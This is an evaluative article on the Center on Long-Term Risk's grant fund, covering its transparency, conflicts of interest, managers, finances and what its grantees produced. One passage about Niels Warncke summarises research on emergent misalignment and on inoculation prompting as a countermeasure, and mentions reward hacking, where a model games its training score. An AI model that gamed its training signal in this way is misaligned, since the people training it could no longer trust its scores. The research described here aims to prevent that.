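Donors can find little information about the grants elsewhere. CLR's review of 2021 named six of the year's grants and linked to some of the results, while its review of 2022 has one sentence on the fund and names no recipients. CLR's transparency page once opened with a commitment to being "as transparent as possible about its activities", but the October 2026 version no longer includes it. Giving What We Can, an organisation that directs donors to charities, lists the fund but has no information on its cost-effectiveness beyond the general promise of its cause and approach. The three recipients it calls "recent" all received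 their grants in 2022.

### The rules and the people who apply them

The fund still accepts applications at any time and decides by majority vote. Individuals, charities and academic institutions can apply, and it is most interested in people who want to do research in CLR's priority areas. Universities may charge overheads of up to 10% of a project's direct costs. CLR used to pay many of the grants through EAF, but has handled them all itself since late 2024. EAF stopped operating in 2025.

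The fund doesn't make grants to CLR or its affiliated projects, because that would be a conflict of interest. In 2024 it gave £3,200 to Niels Warncke and $3,000 to Dylan Xu, each for a "collaborative project with CLR staff before joining as a Fellow". Both grants went to individuals, so they comply with the wording of the rule, but they are harder to reconcile with its purpose. If CLR's staff were working on these projects, CLR benefited from the extra labour, and a donor who chose the fund over CLR might reasonably have expected CLR to pay for it. The sums are small, and the fund might have settled the matter by adding a sentence on who proposed each project and who would use the results.

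These two were part of a wider pattern. Going by the lists of past fellows on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page, at least nine of the 26 grants went to people who had been, or later became, CLR summer research fellows. They received about a fifth of the money. A fellowship gives CLR months to see how someone works, which is much better evidence than an application form. But applicants who never came through CLR's programmes have to compete with people its staff already know, and the fund's managers have close ties to CLR.

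CLR names Tobias Baumann, Emery Cooper and Stefan Torges as the managers for every grant from January 2023 to March 2026. It last lists Chi Nguyen, the fourth manager, in November 2022. Baumann and Torges are CLR trustees. Cooper is a former CLR researcher who moved to the Carnegie Mellon lab that CERR helped to establish.

It is unclear whether Torges is still a manager. Granted AI, a website that collects funding opportunities, lists the three managers as Baumann, Cooper and Tristan Cook, CLR's managing director. Its copy of CLR's fund page includes Cook's biography and leaves out Torges. According to that copy, the fund had made no grants yet in 2025, so the text probably predates October of that year. Yet CLR credits Torges with all three grants made since then. Either Cook took over and CLR kept entering the old names, or the change hadn't yet taken effect. If Cook is now a manager,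 the person who runs CLR also votes on the fund's grants, and the rule against funding CLR matters even more.

### CLR's new leadership and the money left

Cook was promoted after Clifton stepped down as executive director. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) wrote that he was leaving the post because he had come to think we are "clueless" about whether work against s-risks will lower or raise the total suffering we should expect. The other members of CLR's conceptual research team had reached a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not. Clifton moved part-time to Polaris Ventures, mainly to lead its grants for animal welfare, though he wasn't confident that this work avoided the same problem.

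If Clifton is right, the fund can't solve the problem by choosing better people, because a more capable researcher would have a larger effect in a direction nobody can predict. Cook and Mia Taylor, who became interim research director, agreed that long-term effects are hard to foresee and that they were probably unaware of many important considerations. They were still convinced that CLR should continue its work, but did not say in the announcement where they thought Clifton's argument went wrong. Taylor left that August for Forethought, another research group, after concluding that she could do more good on other long-term problems.

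CLR has since narrowed its research. Its review of 2025 describes two main programmes. One studies how language models come to adopt malicious personas, and the other aims to get AI companies to make their systems use safe Pareto improvements. CLR also studies when it is safe to intervene, because it thinks some attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements could undermine them. This work partly addresses Clifton's worry, but only for harms that researchers can think of in advance.

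The same review mentions the fund in half a sentence. CLR wanted to raise $400,000 for 2026 for its own researchers, a community coordinator and computing, rather than for the fund. It also reported that departures in 2024 and 2025 had forced it to put off much of its community work, which may be why the fund made so few grants.

The fund may be running out of money. CLR no longer shows the balance on the fund's page, but the fund held about $650,000 in early December 2021 and has paid out at least $530,000 since. Without new donations or investment gains, it would have at most $120,000 left, less than it gave away in 2024.

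## What is known about how the grants turned out

Nobody seems to have published a systematic evaluation of the CLR Fund's grants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fullest assessment is one sentence in its review of 2021, where it wrote that, as far as it could tell so early, the grants "seem to have resulted in some meaningful publications and activities". It linked to several posts but did not say whether any grants had disappointed it.

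The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) knew that it was weak at evaluating research. At the end of 2020 it planned to have outside experts assess its own work, possibly through surveys, interviews and close reading of particular papers. A year later it admitted that it had lacked the capacity to do this, and that its unusual priorities made evaluation difficult. Since it could not evaluate its own researchers, it was unlikely to do better with its grantees.

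The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), in the version on CLR's own website, lists ten of that year's grants by recipient and purpose but does not assess them. CLR's review of 2023 neither lists nor assesses any grants, and its *2025 Plans* do not mention the fund.

Outsiders have apparently not reviewed the CLR Fund, though they have reviewed CLR itself and other funds. An annual guide for donors to AI safety charities covered CLR's research in 2019, 2020 and 2021. It had separate entries for larger grantmakers such as the Long-Term Future Fund, but none for the CLR Fund. Nuño Sempere, who has reviewed several effective altruist organisations, wrote a retrospective on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019, when the CLR Fund made its first grants.

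The same guide gives a rough idea of what to expect from grants to students. In 2021 its author looked through the papers of the first 15 or so recipients of a PhD fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a very large funder. More than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety in three years, and only two had co-written a paper the author considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy did not intend the fellowship only for safety research, so the comparison is loose.

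### What Jaime Sevilla did with £10,000

Sevilla published a detailed account of his grant when it ended in 2020. He spent the six months as a visiting researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In his first week, he and his supervisor agreed on his goals. These included writing one piece on when it is better to wait before acting and another on quantum computing, working out what to do next, and collaborating with people at the centre.

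The timing project, for which he had requested the grant, went worst. He found it very ambitious and received little positive feedback, so he published it unpolished and moved on. His piece on quantum computing was only a collection of thoughts, but it helped him find a co-author, Jess Riedel, for a paper forecasting progress in the technology. He was proud of that paper but less sure about another, on using quantum computers to break codes. He also dropped an article on epidemics after finding a mistake in it. After about ten applications for graduate study, he won funding for a PhD on Bayesian reasoning at Aberdeen. He concluded that he had surpassed his goals but could have done more to collaborate.

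The managers' doubts about the timing project have held up well. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they had also thought Sevilla was unlikely to make s-risks his main subject, and none of the work in his account is about s-risks. In the draft that persuaded the managers, he and his co-author concluded that quantum computing was not especially relevant to AI alignment, so the managers valued the draft for what it showed about him.

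He left Cambridge wanting to work on forecasting and the effects of new technologies, and later co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts progress in AI. This is a far bigger result than the managers predicted, but it has little to do with the fund's purpose. The grant probably helped, because it gave him six months to try several things and abandon the ones that failed. But the Cambridge centre also gave him a place to work, colleagues and a supervisor, and he was already writing good papers when he applied.

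### What the research grants produced

CLR's reviews of 2020 and 2021 credit publications to the recipients of six of the 20 grants that began before 2022. Those six grants account for a little over a third of the money.

| Recipient | What the grant was for | What CLR lists |
|---|---|---|
| Arif Ahmed | Research and a book on evidential decision theory | Two articles in *Mind*, a philosophy journal |
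| Kaj Sotala | Research on the mind as a set of interacting agents | More posts in his online series |
| Wild Animal Initiative | A long-term approach to wild-animal welfare | A post on designing interventions for the long term |
| Anthony DiGiovanni | Research time during a PhD | A critique of an argument for preventing extinction |
| Nisan Stiennon | Research on what it means for agents to cooperate | A post on higher-order game theory |
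| Samuel Martin | Linking safety plans for many AIs to catastrophe scenarios | Three posts on AI takeover and the speed of AI progress |

Ahmed's articles are the only items in the table from an academic journal. They came out in 2020 and he received the money in October 2019, so he had probably done part of the work before the grant. His short book *Evidential Decision Theory* followed in 2021, which fits the grant's timetable better. The managers hoped his research might eventually help AI systems cooperate, but it is still unclear whether anyone has used it that way.

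The managers particularly liked Sotala's plan to write academic papers, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) mentions only his online series for 2020, the year of the grant. The Wild Animal Initiative published on the subject it had proposed. Stiennon's post is about agents that reason about one another's reasoning, which is close to what he had proposed, but CLR does not list the definition of "trying to cooperate" that he set out to find. CLR made the list around seven months into his year of work, so he may have finished more later.

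Martin's first three posts dealt with the catastrophe scenarios in his proposal. In 2022 he wrote a series on the other half of the proposal with DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who led CLR's research on conflict. The series was about when technical work on preventing conflict between AI systems makes a difference. If developers can make an AI do what they want, it might avoid needless conflict anyway, which would make separate work on conflict redundant. CLR reported that outside researchers had responded well to drafts but that the published series "didn't get much engagement". The fund's managers gave Martin another £26,000 soon afterwards, but CLR's review of 2023 has no account of what he did with it.

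The Modeling Cooperation team seems to have stayed closer to its original subject than the managers recommended. Two of its members, Paolo Bova and Jonas Emanuel Müller, later worked with Benjamin Harack on a model of competition between AI developers. Developers in the model can promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make, which may reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has reported least about its largest grant, which went to a University of Michigan project. CLR's list of its grants for 2021 linked to work by Martin and Stiennon but to nothing from Michigan, which was reasonable because the money had gone out only in October. The two years of funding should have run until about the end of 2023, but CLR's review of that year does not mention the project. Papers may well exist, but CLR has not published how often they were cited or how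 many people use the project's tools, figures it could use to test its hopes for the project.

Of the 26 grants made since June 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) names a finished piece of work only for Paul Rapoport's. This reflects CLR's reporting more than the grantees' output. For example, the grant list omits Nathaniel Sauerberg's 2026 paper with Caspar Oesterheld, although the paper is on safe Pareto improvements, the subject of his grant. The list may omit other results too.

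### Careers after a grant

At least four grantees later joined CLR's staff, beginning with Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2019, within a year of his grant, he published a post on "commitment races", in which each side in a negotiation hurries to lock in its demands before the other does, and so commits before thinking carefully. CLR hired him in 2020. Three years later, it still treated commitment races as a major research topic and believed it had made significant progress in understanding how they could lead to conflict.

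Kokotajlo made less visible progress on acausal interaction, the subject of his grant. At CLR he worked on a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. It holds that by acting well according to other agents' values, we make it more likely that similar agents elsewhere in the universe act well according to ours. CLR credits him with significant progress on a model of this, but his main document on it was still unpublished when he left for OpenAI in early 2022. Much of his published work at CLR was about when powerful AI would arrive. He has since become one of the best-known forecasters in the field, as lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

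DiGiovanni had joined CLR's conflict research group by 2022. He and Clifton wrote a paper for AAAI 2023, a large AI conference, on agents that can commit to revealing private information if others do something in return. This matters because two sides can fail to reach a deal when neither knows how strong the other is and neither wants to reveal its own strength without getting something back. In 2020 the managers had predicted that he would probably make important contributions soon. He went on to do the kind of research they wanted, though its eventual importance is uncertain.

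The effect of Winston Oswald-Drummond's grant is harder to judge. The fund paid for a consultant to help him change universities, and about two years later he started as CLR's community manager. CLR has not said whether the transfer succeeded. The managers had already cited his commitment to CLR's mission, so he might have been a strong candidate for the job without the consultant.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says that Niels Warncke was leading its empirical research by late 2025, about a year and a half after his grant. By then CLR had collaborated on the original paper about emergent misalignment and led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Researchers using this method take training examples that contain bad behaviour and add an instruction that asks for it. The model then tends to learn to behave this way when told to, rather than all the time. Anthropic later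 found that the method worked against reward hacking, in which a model games the score used to train it, and against the wider misbehaviour that can follow. This may be the most widely used research connected with any of the fund's grantees, but CLR had already chosen Warncke as a fellow when the fund paid him.

Of the people who did not join CLR after their grants, Oesterheld has stayed closest to the fund's priorities. By 2023 he was working with CLR researchers on surrogate goals for language models, the project that led to the 2026 experiments. In 2021, two workshops at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, accepted a paper that Johannes Treutlein co-wrote with CLR staff. It deals with agents that want to cooperate but disagree about which of several deals is fair. The managers had hoped for occasional contributions of this kind.

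For some other grants, CLR has published only early signs of results, or none. Rory Svarc became a CLR summer fellow the year after his grant. Timothy Chan received three grants, which suggests that the managers remained confident in him, but CLR has not told donors what he achieved. Its reviews also include no results for Tobias Pulver's degree in Zurich, Riley Harris's travel or the work of Animal Ethics.

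### How much the grants caused

The CLR Fund chose people partly for their past work, places on competitive courses and commitment to the cause, all of which make later success more likely with or without a grant. If a fund supports ten strong students and seven become productive researchers, but six of them would have done so anyway, the fund caused only one of the seven successes. Successes are also easier to find than failures, because people who publish papers or join research groups leave public traces and people who give up usually don't.

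Several organisations can claim credit for the same success. The Center on Long-Term Risk credited its 2020 summer fellowship with at least four hires and two grants. DiGiovanni received a place on that fellowship, a grant and later a job, and any of the three could have been decisive. Oesterheld had developed some of the ideas behind safe Pareto improvements while working for CLR's predecessor, and he and Vincent Conitzer presented them at a workshop in 2020, before Oesterheld received his grant. CERR's $3 million for the Carnegie Mellon lab probably helped his field more than $100,000 for his own time and travel.

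One way to estimate the fund's effect would be to compare its grantees with applicants it narrowly rejected. CLR has not published such a comparison. It might not learn much from one, since it has made only 46 grants and one or two unusual careers could decide the result.

The best evidence comes from applicants or the fund's managers, who said that several grantees would otherwise have spent much of their time teaching or in jobs outside research. These accounts may be optimistic, but it is much easier to believe that the grants paid for research time than that they were responsible for a grantee's later career.

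Even complete information about careers would not show whether the fund had reduced s-risks. If its research helps prevent a catastrophic conflict between AI systems, for example, nobody will be able to observe a conflict that did not happen. At the start of 2022, CLR judged that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not yet robust enough to put into practice without further study. Clifton later came to doubt that anyone could tell whether such work helps or harms.

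A defender of the fund could reply that looking at the typical grant makes little sense, because a few people account for much of the progress in a young field. A fund that backs people early may therefore waste most of its money and still do very well. The fund's record partly supports this argument. Sevilla, Kokotajlo and Warncke have probably had the most outside influence of its grantees, and their grants together cost about $44,000, less than 3% of what the fund has paid out.

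But this argument makes it more important to know how much the grant contributed to the outcome. If Sevilla's grant raised the chance that Epoch AI would exist by 20 percentage points, Epoch would have to be worth $8 million to the fund's donors for that grant alone to justify the fund's total spending of $1.6 million. If it raised the chance by one point, Epoch would have to be worth $160 million. Donors who care mainly about s-risks might not value Epoch at either amount.

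The other large successes have different weaknesses as evidence for the fund. Oesterheld's work is the closest to what the fund wanted, but he had started it long before the grant. Warncke's team has clearly influenced other AI researchers, but he was already in the process of joining CLR. Kokotajlo is probably the fund's best case, because the grant was meant to double his research time, he soon wrote about a danger that CLR went on to study for years, and he had not yet worked there. But the managers chose him before they opened the fund to applications.
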